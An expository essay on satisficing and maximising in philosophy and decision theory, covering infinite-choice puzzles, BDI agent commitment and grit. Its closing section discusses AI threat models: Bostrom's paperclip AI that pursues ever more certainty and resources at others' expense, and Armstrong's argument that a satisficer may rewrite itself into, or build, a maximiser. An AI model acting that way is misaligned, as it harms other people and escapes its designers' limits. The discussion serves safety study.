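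Tucker defended the second seller by distinguishing two things a reason can do. A reason *requires* a choice if it would be wrong to ignore it when there is no opposing reason. For example, the pain of an operation requires a patient to refuse it unless she has a reason to have it, such as saving her life. A reason *justifies* a choice if it makes that choice acceptable, and Tucker held that some reasons justify without requiring. He proposed that the advantage of a better option requires people to take it only if the alternative is not good enough. If the alternative is good enough, the advantage justifies taking the better option but does not require it. The extra $10,000 would then be a good reason to take the higher offer, but the seller could still ignore it. Her reason for taking the lower offer is the $200,000, which would have justified taking the higher offer just as well.

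This shows that Pettit's objection relies on a premise its supporters had not defended, namely that a reason to prefer the better option can be set aside only for a competing reason. Tucker admitted that he had no positive argument for satisficing and called the result a kind of stalemate. The examples don't settle the matter, because declining a snack seems sensible while signing the worse of two otherwise identical contracts seems perverse, and Tucker's proposal treats them alike. Schmidtz's explanation for part of the appeal of Slote's view is that people approve of a seller who accepts the first fair offer because refusing fair offers is risky in real life, and a philosopher can't remove that influence on their judgement by stipulating that there is no risk.

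Philosophers of religion have since taken up the distinction. Some defenders of theism hold that God could create a world less good than another he could have created. *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)* (2016) argues that they need only the idea of a competing consideration. Kraay (2019), in *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?*, replies that it is far from clear that this idea defeats the arguments for atheism.

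Settling for enough is harder to defend in ethics, where other people may bear the loss. If good enough results always sufficed, a rescuer who could save ten people or nine with the same effort would be free to save nine. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, writes that many philosophers find satisficing consequentialism wildly implausible because it permits such gratuitous shortfalls. He also describes a repair by Richard Yetter Chappell, which limits the effort required instead of the results. Nobody has to exert more than a certain amount of willpower, but everyone has to do as much good as they can with the effort they do exert, so the rescuer must save all ten. Slater grants that this avoids the obvious objections but argues that it runs into another. In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* (2020), Chappell makes a separate proposal, in which maximising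 determines what people have most reason to do and satisficing determines only what they are obliged to do. In the earlier dispute, this would make Pettit right about reasons, but Slote's moderate person would have no duty to do better.

### Settling for enough in one thing to do better overall

Schmidtz defended satisficing in another way. He distinguished a local optimum, the best result in one part of life, from a global optimum, the best life as a whole. Time spent looking for a better house is time away from children, work and health, so someone who wants her life to go well should often take the first house that will do. In his view, satisficing is valuable only as a means to the best life as a whole. Michael Byron, a critic of satisficing, likewise accepted choosing a lesser good as a means to the best overall in *Satisficing and optimality* (1998).

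House-hunters can limit their search by setting a deadline and taking the best house they have found by then, or by setting a standard and taking the first house that meets it. Schmidtz suspected that a standard is better for people who know exactly what they want. Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he had listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one with at least 85 per cent of them. The first house he saw had 85 per cent, and he bought it and stayed. A deadline works better for people who know little about what they want but can compare what they see.

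Contentment is also useful after the search ends. Someone who moves to a slightly better house every month keeps paying the costs of moving and never enjoys the benefits. People benefit from some goods, such as a marriage, only once they stop looking for something better.

Tucker reports that Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan extended this idea by suggesting that a person may get the most out of life by acquiring the habit of wanting only enough, for its own sake. She would then decline the snack without thinking about her life as a whole, just as Slote's moderate person does, and would differ only in her reason for having the habit. This explains most ordinary cases of moderation without Tucker's claim about reasons, but it assumes there is a best life, or at least a best policy, for the habit to serve.

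### When every option has a better one

Some choices have no best option. In *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?* (1983), John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves every day forever. In Schmidtz's version, the owner is immortal and would always do better to wait one more day. If he waits whenever waiting is better, he never drinks the wine.

Suppose someone must choose when to drink a wine that keeps improving forever. How much he gives up by choosing a day depends on how the wine improves. If it is worth 100 × n/(n + 1) after n days, it is worth 50 after one day, 90 after nine and 99 after ninety-nine, but never reaches 100. Any late day will do, since waiting longer adds little. If the wine is worth n after n days, however, no day is close to the best, so any threshold for "good enough" is arbitrary. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite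 Decisions, and Binding*, concluded that in such a case one can only rank the choices, with day 100 better than day 10 and day 1,000 better still.

Roy Sorensen argued in 2006 that any choice is irrational when a better option is always available. Schmidtz had taken a different view in 1992, arguing that the owner of a wine that keeps improving must decide both whether to drink it someday or wait forever, and which day to drink it. Drinking it someday is clearly better than waiting forever, so he might resolve to drink it by the end of the year and choose New Year's Eve. He can show that he was right to set a deadline, even though he can't show that New Year's Eve is better than the day after.

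Landesman's *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (1995) gives the puzzle a more realistic form. Suppose a fund of €1 million grows by 3 per cent a year after inflation, and there will always be people in need. If the trustees wait a year, they can do 3 per cent more good. After a century they have €19.2 million, and the same argument still favours waiting. If they always follow it, the fund never pays out and helps nobody.

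Real trustees also face war, fraud and bad investments, but these risks don't always give them a reason to stop waiting. With a 4 per cent chance each year of losing everything, they should give the money away now. With a 2 per cent chance, the expected sum still grows by about 0.9 per cent a year. After a century it is €2.5 million, though there is an 87 per cent chance that nothing is left. Trustees who maximise the expected sum would keep waiting while the chance that the money ever helps anyone falls towards zero.

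### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius and colleagues devised a case in which always taking the better option leads to something worse than a missed opportunity. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden; otherwise she can stay. She wants above all to stay, and after that to have as much apple as possible.

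Suppose the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. Staying is worth 100 to Eve and the whole apple is worth 1.

| Pieces Eve takes | Does she stay? | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 100 |
| The first | Yes | 100.5 |
| The first two | Yes | 100.75 |
| The first ten | Yes | 100.999 |
| All | No | 1 |

Satan's argument goes like this.

1. Consider the first piece, and hold fixed what Eve does about all the others.
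2. If she takes only finitely many others, she will stay either way, so taking the first piece gets her more apple.
3. If she takes infinitely many others, she will have to leave either way, so she may as well have the extra apple.
4. Taking the first piece is therefore better whatever else she does.
5. The same holds for the second piece, the third and every other piece, so she should take them all.

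Eve takes all of the infinitely many pieces and is expelled. The total value rises with each piece she takes and approaches 101, but taking all of them is worth 1. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls this a discontinuity at infinity.

If Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once, the mistake is in the last step. The step would be sound with finitely many pieces, because some selection would be best and would have to include every piece that improves any selection it joins. But no selection is best when there are infinitely many pieces, so the step fails. Eve should choose some large finite number, such as the first million, and accept that a million and one would have been better.

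Eve could decide about the pieces one at a time, making each decision twice as fast as the last so that she finishes within an hour. What she should do then depends on whether she can bind herself. If she can commit irrevocably to taking the first million pieces and no more, she is in the same position as before. If she can change her mind, the plan fails because after a million pieces she can take one more without being expelled, and she prefers more apple. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that when she is sure her present choice won't affect her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece.

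The binding must also be extremely reliable. Jamie Dreier pointed out that if Eve has even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, she will take infinitely many pieces with probability 1, because infinitely many are still to come.

If Eve can't bind herself, satisficing permits her to stop but doesn't ensure that she will. If she is a satisficer in Tucker's strict sense and a million pieces are enough for her, she has a reason to take the next piece, but she may either ignore it or act on it. The same is true of every later piece, and if she always takes the next one, she is expelled like the maximiser. She therefore also needs a settled habit of stopping when she has enough.

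One could also deny that every step is rational, but there is no particular piece that Eve should have refused. Arntzenius and colleagues also rejected any rule that condemns the whole series while approving each choice in it. They argued that people make decisions one at a time, so such a rule could never change what anyone does. They concluded that Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, and that this inability is not irrational. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, disagreed. He argued that if a decision rule leads to disaster for people who can't bind themselves, that does count against the rule, and that excusing it has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory.

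The case also casts doubt on a standard test of rationality. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each of which a person is willing to make, that leaves her worse off than when she began. Philosophers often treat being vulnerable to a money pump as proof that a person's preferences are irrational. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* shows that people in Eve's position are vulnerable to one, though there is no obvious fault in wanting to stay in the Garden and eat apple.

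### The self-torturer

Nobody makes infinitely many choices, but a similar problem can arise with a thousand, as in Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man wears a medical device that gives him an electric current, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may stay where he is or move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never move down. He can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, so each week he prefers to take the money. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

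With finitely many settings, one might expect a best place to stop. Suppose the pain at setting s is as bad for him as losing 20 × s² dollars. His net gain is then 10,000s − 20s², which is largest at setting 250, where he has $2.5 million and the pain is as bad as losing $1.25 million. The next step would add $10,020 of harm for $10,000 in cash, so he should stop. Some such point must exist if his pain can be valued in dollars at all. If the whole climb does him more than $10 million of harm, at least one of the thousand steps must do more than $10,000 of harm.

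Quinn's puzzle arises because the man can't feel that step, so it is hard to see why it should be worth $10,020 to him. If it isn't, his preferences are circular. He prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers 0 to 1,000, so no setting is best even though there are only 1,001. Quinn answered that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point beforehand and keep to it, even though he will prefer one more step when he gets there. Arntzenius and colleagues thought this kind of revocable plan useless to Eve. Quinn's solution works only if a good plan can still bind someone who would now like to break it.

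In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman explained the puzzle by the kind of goal the self-torturer has. He wants more money, but he also wants a life without much pain, and no exact setting separates such a life from a painful one. Writing a book is a similar project. An author may take any particular afternoon off, since no single afternoon stops her from finishing, provided she doesn't take too many. Likewise, the self-torturer may take any one of the earlier steps and may also stop at any of them. He doesn't need to choose a precise limit in advance, as long as he stops before his life becomes painful.

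On this account, the requirement to stop applies to the whole series and not to any single step. Arntzenius and colleagues rejected this kind of rule. Tenenbaum defended it at length in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), arguing that someone can act rationally at every moment of a period and still be irrational over the whole period. Luke Elson had objected in 2016 that vague projects may just be cases of the ancient paradox of the heap, in which taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy it, but taking them all does. If the self-torturer's case is of that kind, it shows that people are bad at locating the wrong step, and the theory of rational choice need not change.

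Tenenbaum and Raffman describe ordinary projects well, and they explain how the self-torturer can have gone wrong without going wrong in any particular week. Their account helps him less while he is deciding when to stop. On their account, he may stop at setting 200 and must stop eventually, but the same will be true next week. Quinn's fixed limit is arbitrary, but the self-torturer can tell when he has reached it.

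### Getting closer to an ideal that is out of reach

When an ideal is out of reach, meeting as many of its conditions as possible can be a mistake. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if one condition of an optimum can't be met, meeting the others is in general no longer the best course, even where that is still possible.

For example, suppose one factory is the only supplier of a product. Making each unit costs €20 and produces smoke that does €30 of damage to the neighbours. At a price of €P, customers buy 100 − P units. The ideal requires both competition among suppliers and a charge on producers for the smoke. The net benefit to the town is what the product is worth to customers minus the production cost and the smoke damage.

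| Competition? | Charge for smoke? | Units sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40 | €1,200 |
| Yes | No | 80 | €800 |
| No | Yes | 25 | €937.50 |
| Yes | Yes | 50 | €1,250 |

The town does best with both competition and a charge for smoke, but it does better with neither than with only one. The monopolist sells less to keep the price up, which also limits the smoke. Competition alone lowers the price to €20 and doubles the smoke, while a charge alone makes a monopolist who already sells too little sell even less.

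Under the theorem, meeting one more condition still helps if the conditions don't affect one another. If they do, one has to treat the condition that can't be met as a fixed limit and work out again what is best within it.

The same applies to a satisficer who sets a separate standard for each feature of a flat. Suppose the flat-hunter's ideal flat is within walking distance of her office and has no parking space, because a space adds to the rent and she would have no car. If she can find nothing within walking distance, she will need a car. A distant flat with parking then suits her better than a distant flat without it, though it differs from her ideal in two respects instead of one.

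## Rules for keeping and dropping a goal

Quinn's self-torturer does well only if he keeps to a limit that he would prefer to exceed when he reaches it. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that having little time to think also gives people a more ordinary reason to keep to their plans. On his view, an intention brings *commitment*, the disposition to keep a goal without reconsidering it at every step.

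### Why not reconsider all the time?

An ideal agent could work out at every moment which action has the highest expected utility, but a real agent needs time to do this. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. Someone who reconsiders every route to the station at each corner may miss a train they would have caught by sticking to any one of them.

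A settled plan also limits what she has to think about. Once she has decided on the 8:10 train, she only has to work out how to reach the station, and she can tell a colleague when to expect her.

The disadvantage is that she may walk to the station on the day of a strike. Bratman therefore recommended a habit of not reconsidering a plan unless it runs into a significant problem, such as the world differing in a relevant way from what she expected. He also favoured reconsidering occasionally when the stakes are high and she can easily take time to think calmly.

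Bratman and colleagues turned this into a design for artificial agents. A filter discards new options that conflict with the agent's current plans, and an override lets some of them through for consideration. An agent whose override seldom triggers is *bold*, and one whose override triggers easily is *cautious*. A bold agent sometimes carries on with a plan it would have dropped on reflection, while a cautious agent sometimes spends time reconfirming what it already intended to do.

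### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) states in formal logic which discoveries can end a commitment. An agent x has a *persistent goal* that p if three conditions hold.

1. It wants p to become true later.
2. It believes that p is not true now.
3. It will not drop the goal before it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

In symbols, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and □ for "from now on, always":

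P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)).

BEFORE(a, b) means that a becomes true before b does.

The definition solves a puzzle from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. Nell is tied to a railway track, and Dudley has a plan to save her. He trusts his plan, so he believes she will be safe. He concludes that she doesn't need saving and drops the plan, and the train hits her. Cohen and Levesque's agent avoids this mistake because it keeps the goal until it believes Nell is already safe, not just that she will be.

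The third condition is about the agent's beliefs, which may be false. If Dudley mistakes a sack on the platform for Nell, he stops while she is still on the track. If he misreads the timetable and thinks the train has already passed, he gives up on someone he could have saved, which is premature stopping.

The agent may also never form either belief. A proofreader who wants to be certain that no misprint remains never forms one, and neither does a planner that searches forever for a plan that doesn't exist. In tests, some language-model agents have carried on even when they had decisive evidence. Cohen and Levesque ruled out endless pursuit by assuming that agents eventually drop every goal of this kind. Together with the definition, this assumption implies that the agent will eventually believe either that it has succeeded or that it never will, but it doesn't give the agent a way to reach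 that belief.

Someone applying the rule also has to decide how sure they must be to count as believing that a goal is unachievable. If the woman with the damaged disk has to be 99 per cent sure that the file is gone, she stops after 21 failures, whatever the file is worth. Weighing costs against the file's value gave limits of 5 for the €10 file and 58 for the €1,000,000 one, so a rule based only on belief makes her try too long for the cheap file and give up too soon on the valuable one.

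Cohen and Levesque called an agent fanatically committed if it can drop a goal only when it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. They therefore defined a second kind of persistent goal, which the agent can also drop when it stops believing that some further condition holds. For example, someone who wants to move only because of a new job can stop looking for a flat if the job falls through, even though suitable flats exist.

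### A delivery robot at a closed pharmacy

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff compared three policies for dropping an intention in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991). A BDI agent acts on its beliefs, desires and intentions. Under *blind commitment*, the agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. Under *single-minded commitment*, it also drops the intention when it no longer believes success is possible. Under *open-minded commitment*, it keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded or no longer has the outcome as a goal.

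Suppose a robot is taking a parcel to a pharmacy that has closed for good. What it does depends on its policy and what it finds out. The table also includes variations on this case.

| Situation | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice on the door announces the closure | Keeps trying | Drops the delivery | Drops the delivery |
| There is no notice, and the robot believes that someone may still open | Keeps trying | Keeps trying | Keeps trying |
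| The pharmacy is only closed until Monday | Keeps trying | Keeps trying | Keeps trying unless its goals change |
| The pharmacy is open, but the sender cancels and the robot's goals change accordingly | Keeps trying | Keeps trying | Drops the delivery |
| The robot leaves the parcel next door and believes that it has delivered it | Stops | Stops | Stops |

The open-minded robot drops the delivery when it reads the notice because, in Rao and Georgeff's basic system, an agent can only have goals it believes are possible. Without a notice, all three robots keep knocking on a door that nobody will open. None of the policies specifies how many unanswered knocks should make the robot stop believing the delivery is possible.

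Single-minded commitment is similar to a persistent goal, but the two differ when the robot is unsure whether it can succeed. Suppose rain has made the notice unreadable, so the robot can't tell whether it can deliver the parcel. A single-minded robot drops the delivery because it no longer believes that success is possible, while a robot with a persistent goal continues because it doesn't believe that success is impossible. A designer who thinks stopping too early is worse than wasting effort would prefer the persistent goal.

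Of the three, only open-minded commitment lets the robot drop a delivery that is still possible but no longer wanted. But it works only as well as the process that changes the robot's goals. If a shorter errand can replace the delivery at any moment, the robot may spend the day starting errands without finishing any.

### What happened in Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) describes a simulation that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built to compare strategies for deciding when to think. A robot moves about in a world that changes unpredictably, and the experimenter can adjust both the robot and the world. They hypothesized that the best strategy depends largely on the environment.

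David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this with a simplified Tileworld in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). Holes appeared on a grid and later vanished, and a robot scored points by reaching them in time. They measured the robot's *effectiveness*, the points it scored divided by the points it could have scored, and varied how fast the world changed relative to the robot and how long the robot took to plan. A bold robot carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsidered after every step.

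The bold robot did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious one spent time reviewing plans that were still good. The cautious robot tended to do better when the world changed fast, because it abandoned holes that had vanished and noticed new ones. Longer planning times favoured the bold robot. Kinny and Georgeff also tried bold robots that reconsidered after particular events, and found that they did better if they reconsidered when their target hole vanished.

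An invented example shows where these differences come from. Each robot takes one unit of time to move one step and 0.2 units to decide where to go. The nearest new hole is always ten steps away. The bold robot decides once per hole, and the cautious robot decides before every step. A third robot decides once per hole but has an alarm that sounds when the hole vanishes and takes no time to monitor. The table gives the average number of holes each robot fills in 1,000 units of time.

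| Chance per unit of time that a hole vanishes | Bold | Cautious | Bold with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97 | 83 | 97 |
| 1% | 88 | 78 | 93 |
| 5% | 58 | 58 | 73 |
| 10% | 33 | 39 | 52 |
| 20% | 10 | 14 | 23 |

The bold robot does better than the cautious one until the chance reaches about 5 per cent, after which it wastes too many trips on holes that no longer exist. If each decision took as long as a step, the bold robot would do better at every rate of change, because holes also vanish while a robot is deciding. The robot with the alarm does at least as well as both others throughout. It gets the benefit of constant checking without having to check, but only because this world provides a reliable signal that the goal is lost.

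Pollack and her colleagues later repeated and extended Kinny and Georgeff's experiments in a richer Tileworld, and again found that the value of filtering out new options depended significantly on the environment. Other computer scientists defined an ideal in which an agent deliberates exactly when doing so would change its intentions. An agent usually has to deliberate to find out whether deliberation would change them, so it can only approximate this ideal. One approach lets the agent choose between acting and deliberating as conditions change, instead of fixing its boldness in advance. Like Russell and Wefald's method, this approach relies on estimates of the value of further deliberation.

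A robot in Tileworld can look to see whether its hole is still there. People with difficult long-term goals rarely get such clear evidence, so looking more often doesn't settle whether their goal is still achievable. They also have to decide how much to conclude from each setback.

### Grit and the evidence of failure

Psychologists call the capacity to persevere with hard, long-term goals *grit*. Morton and Paul (2019) argued in *Grit* that this capacity takes more than willpower. For example, a graduate student who leaves academia after a series of rejections may have concluded from them that she won't succeed, rather than given in to temptation.

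Suppose a student values a PhD at 10, a career in law at 7, and failing at either at 0. She has a 90 per cent chance of success in law, so law has an expected value of 6.3. She starts the PhD with an 80 per cent chance of finishing, and each setback is twice as likely if she is going to fail as if she is going to finish. If she revises her estimate after every setback, she will leave after two.

| Setbacks | Chance of finishing, revised each time | Expected value of continuing | Estimate of a student with a high threshold |
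|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 8.0 | 80% |
| 1 | 67% | 6.7 | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 5.0 | 80% |
| 3 | 33% | 3.3 | 80% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.0 | 20% |

Morton and Paul worried that anyone who switches as soon as another option looks better will complete few long projects, because most such projects go through periods when success looks unlikely. They did not object to quitting once the evidence is compelling. Refusing to reconsider would also be a mistake, because quitting is often right and people need bad news to improve.

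They proposed that a person who commits to a goal may raise her *evidential threshold*, meaning how compelling new evidence has to be before she changes her belief about succeeding. A student who is still choosing a subject can rule out English after one disastrous paper. Once she has committed to physics, one bad exam should not convince her that she can't do physics. She still takes the exam seriously by changing how she studies and remembering the result. If bad results keep coming, she eventually becomes much less confident of succeeding, as the student in the last column does after four setbacks.

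The higher threshold applies only to new evidence. An adult who has often tried to run a mile in under ten minutes and never succeeded can't make herself a promising middle-distance runner by resolving to become one, because she already has compelling evidence that she will fail.

Morton and Paul also thought that the right threshold depends on how much harm failure would do. A student with money and family support can risk persisting with a course that she may fail, but a low-income student who fails one may lose his funding and have to leave college. They suggested that people in severe poverty or facing discrimination may do better to remain highly sensitive to signs of failure. Radoilska (2023), in *Is Grit Irrational for Akratic Agents?*, disagrees in the case of addiction. A person who has relapsed many times has strong evidence that he will relapse again, but she argues that he may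 and even should resist this evidence, because heeding it would make his situation worse. Her fictional cases, which draw on a psychiatrist's clinical practice, also show the danger of resisting such evidence. In one, a retired executive is convinced that alcohol will no longer be a problem, stops taking his medication so that he can enjoy his farewell party, and goes back to heavy drinking.

### Does a higher threshold license wishful thinking?

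After three setbacks, the committed student in the table still gives herself an 80 per cent chance of success, when the evidence supports only 33 per cent. She seems to believe this because it helps her continue. Morton and Paul reply that the belief's usefulness is never one of her reasons for holding it. Usefulness matters only in choosing between ways of weighing evidence that all meet the standards of accuracy and knowledge, and none of these allows her to ignore compelling evidence that she will fail. *Evidence Thresholds and The Partiality of Relational Faith* similarly distinguishes requiring more evidence from giving some of the evidence undue weight.

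Their reply depends on *permissivism*, the view that the same evidence can sometimes rationally support more than one belief. The reply doesn't help the student in the table, because the example fixes how much each setback shows. A real student doesn't know how much each one shows. If setbacks are only 1.2 times as likely among students who will fail as among those who will succeed, three of them lower her chance from 80 to 70 per cent, and continuing is still worth more than law. If she can reasonably think that setbacks are anywhere between 1.2 times and twice as likely, she can defend any figure from 33 to 70 per cent. This gives her some room for optimism, but less than a rule of ignoring the first three setbacks, which would keep her at 80.

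In *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) also give practical considerations a role when the evidence permits more than one attitude. Unlike Morton and Paul, they allow these considerations to be reasons for the belief itself.

In *No Grit without Freedom*, Marušić (2022) raised the problem of a person who thinks her chances in physics are very poor and then commits herself to it. She would be irrational to raise her estimate just because she has committed herself. Morton and Paul avoid this by applying the higher threshold only to new evidence. But then, Marušić objected, the less she considers her chances beforehand, the more room she has for grit afterwards. She would also struggle to tell a bookmaker why she will succeed where many others have failed. On Morton and Paul's account, the true answer is that her commitment justifies a higher threshold, but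 she can't cite this as evidence that she will succeed.

Marušić distinguished rational from irrational persistence by how far success depends on a person's own efforts. A student who keeps submitting papers to a leading journal and a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine may face similar odds, but only the student's persistence seems rational, because she can write a better paper and he can't influence the machine. In Marušić's view, the student should treat rejections as information about how difficult her task is and respond creatively, instead of asking what her chances are.

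This explains the contrast with the gambler well, but it doesn't settle when the student should quit. Morton and Paul had objected to an earlier version of his view, arguing that a person with a hard goal often doesn't know whether continued effort will be enough. Setbacks are part of her evidence about that, so she can't treat them only as information about how to try harder.

A person can also persevere without being optimistic about her chances. In *Hope as a Source of Grit*, Rioux (2022) imagines two novelists, Gabriel and Jules, who have been rejected by the same six publishers. They want success equally and agree that it is unlikely, but Jules gives up and Gabriel continues. Rioux argues that Gabriel pays more attention to how good success would be than to the odds, so he gives more weight to options that might turn out very well.

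She used Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*, which lets people give chances more or less weight than their probability. Suppose that a published novel is worth 100 to each man, failure is worth nothing and an ordinary job is worth 20 for certain. With a 10 per cent chance of publication, continuing has an expected utility of 10, so Jules takes the job. If Gabriel weights a chance p by its square root, continuing is worth √0.1 × 100, or about 32, so he keeps writing. Jules would quit at any chance below 20 per cent, while Gabriel, with the same belief about his prospects, should quit only when he thinks the chance is below 4 per cent.

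## Whether a "good enough" threshold would stop a powerful AI

A very capable AI system that failed to stop could use up things other people need, whereas a novelist who keeps trying for too long mostly wastes his own time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that giving such a system a modest goal, though a natural precaution, may not be enough to make it stop.

### A hundred paperclips

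Bostrom's example is an AI whose only goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips, say 100. Even after making them, the AI might not switch itself off, because it can't be certain that it has 100. It may have miscounted, or its sensors or memory may be faulty. Given its goal, any action that makes success slightly more likely is better than doing nothing. It could therefore keep building counting devices and computers, even if this harms everyone else. Bostrom called this infrastructure profusion. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, illustrates it with a goal of only ten paperclips.

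Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI and it is 99 per cent sure it has 100 paperclips. A recount has a 90 per cent chance of revealing any shortfall, and the AI would then make the missing clips. The recount raises the chance of success to 99.9 per cent, a gain of 0.009. Another recount gains 0.0009, and the one after that 0.00009. The gains never reach zero, so a maximiser that loses nothing by checking keeps checking forever.

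If each recount carries a penalty of 0.002, the AI stops after one, because the next would gain only 0.0009. It also has no reason to start a project with a penalty above 0.001, such as building a better counter, because only 0.001 is left to gain. Even if the penalty were only a billionth per recount, the AI would stop after seven.

Bostrom's argument depends on what the AI treats as a drawback of continuing. People stop counting paperclips because they have other things to do. An AI that cares only about paperclips has nothing else to do, and once the clips are made, it loses nothing by using more steel and electricity. Its designers can make it treat such uses as drawbacks, but they have to think of them first.

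The reading group's guide quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who attributes the urge to dominate to natural selection in certain primates and sees no reason why an intelligent machine should have it. This is a good reply to the idea that intelligence brings ambition. But Bostrom's AI would keep going even without ambition if it couldn't confirm that it had met its goal and had no reason to do anything else.

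A deadline would help. If the goal is to have 100 paperclips at noon, nothing the AI does after noon can affect whether it succeeded. It may still take drastic steps before noon, but it has less time to benefit from large investments. Members of the reading group also suggested limiting the AI's energy or computing time, or letting it settle for being between 89 and 95 per cent certain of success. One member replied that Bostrom had discussed similar limits at length and thought the AI would still be extremely difficult to constrain.

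### Which acceptable plan?

An AI that settles for 95 per cent certainty is a satisficer. Armstrong (2011) explained the appeal of this design in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and it accepts any expected utility of at least 9. Once it is 90 per cent sure it has made ten, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9. It then has no reason to make more paperclips or recount those it has.

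In 2015 Armstrong argued that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. Suppose an agent can meet its standard by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could just press the button, or it could first send out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. Both plans meet the standard, so the agent may choose either. A threshold doesn't define a minimum or require the agent to look for one, although people tend to imagine that a satisficer will do the minimum required.

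This matters less for Simon's house-seller, who waits for offers and accepts the first good one, because the offers come from buyers and none of them is dangerous. An AI that plans has to come up with its own options, so the first acceptable plan it finds depends on where it starts looking. It will probably find something harmless if it starts with small changes to what people ordinarily do, but if it starts elsewhere, the threshold won't direct it towards harmless plans.

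### Becoming a maximiser

Armstrong's 2011 post is about one acceptable plan in particular, in which the satisficer turns itself into a maximiser. With U for utility and E for its expected value, he argued that in general

E(U, if some agent maximises U) ≥ E(U, if some agent satisfices U).

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so a satisficer that decides differently in the same position gets less expected utility. If a satisficer has a complicated plan that meets its standard, it can therefore also meet the standard by becoming a maximiser and working out the details afterwards. This may be simpler for an agent that can easily rewrite its own program. Armstrong allowed one exception, where others penalise an agent for being a maximiser. A reader made the related point that a satisficer might keep its demands modest because an attempt to take over would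 provoke opposition and could fail.

A critic might ask why an agent that already meets its standard would change. Another reader answered with an invented game show. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips. She tosses a coin and gets 8 paperclips if she loses. If she wins, she is offered 9, which she can turn down to get 10. She knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her standard.

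| Sally's rule | If she loses the toss | If she wins | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer with a standard of 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Maximiser | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Before the toss, staying a satisficer gives her 8.5, which is below her standard, and becoming a maximiser gives her 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

Sally applies her standard again at every step, so she can't count on herself to refuse the 9. If she could choose a whole strategy in advance and keep to it, she could plan to refuse the 9 without becoming a maximiser. Armstrong replied that such an agent would already be acting as a maximiser in many situations. But it does so only when it has to. With a standard of 8.4, Sally could accept the 9 and would not need to change.

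The title of Armstrong's post is stronger than his argument. A satisficer that falls short of its standard may have a reason to become a maximiser, but one that meets its standard is only free to become one. That freedom is still a problem for a designer who chose a satisficer for safety. Forbidding the agent to change its own program would not be enough, because it could build a separate maximiser that continues after the satisficer has met its standard.

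### Applying the standard to the objective

Some of Armstrong's readers thought he had put the threshold in the wrong place. His agent's utility still rises with every paperclip, and only its decision rule makes it settle for fewer. One reader compared this to describing an honest man as someone who wants to maximise his money but lives under laws he can suspend whenever he likes. He argued that the threshold should apply to the objective itself, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to the agent.

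Capping the number of paperclips at 9 before taking the average matters when the agent can gamble. Suppose it can either make 9 paperclips for certain or take a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹. Without the cap, the expected number from the gamble is 10, so an agent that only requires an expected 9 may take it, though it will almost certainly end up with nothing. With the cap, the gamble has an expected value of only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the agent makes the 9 paperclips.

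Armstrong answered that an agent that maximises a capped objective is just a maximiser with a limit on its utility. He was right, and such an agent also has Bostrom's problem. If the cap is nine paperclips, the agent gains nothing from a tenth, but it can always gain a little by becoming more certain that it has nine. A designer can both cap the objective and accept a less than perfect chance of reaching the cap. The following table compares four rules for the AI that makes 100 paperclips, assuming its objective includes no other penalties.

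| The agent accepts | Has it a reason to continue at 99% certainty? | Would it prefer a one-in-a-million chance of a billion clips to a certain 100? | Would it prefer a destructive plan that is certain to make 100 to a harmless one with a 99% chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the highest expected number of clips | Yes, to make more | Yes | Yes |
| Any expected number of at least 95 | No | It may take either | It may take either |
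| Only the highest chance of at least 100 | Yes, to check | No | Yes |
| Any plan with at least a 95% chance of 100 | No | No | It may take either |

The last rule avoids both endless checking and absurd gambles, but it still permits the destructive plan.

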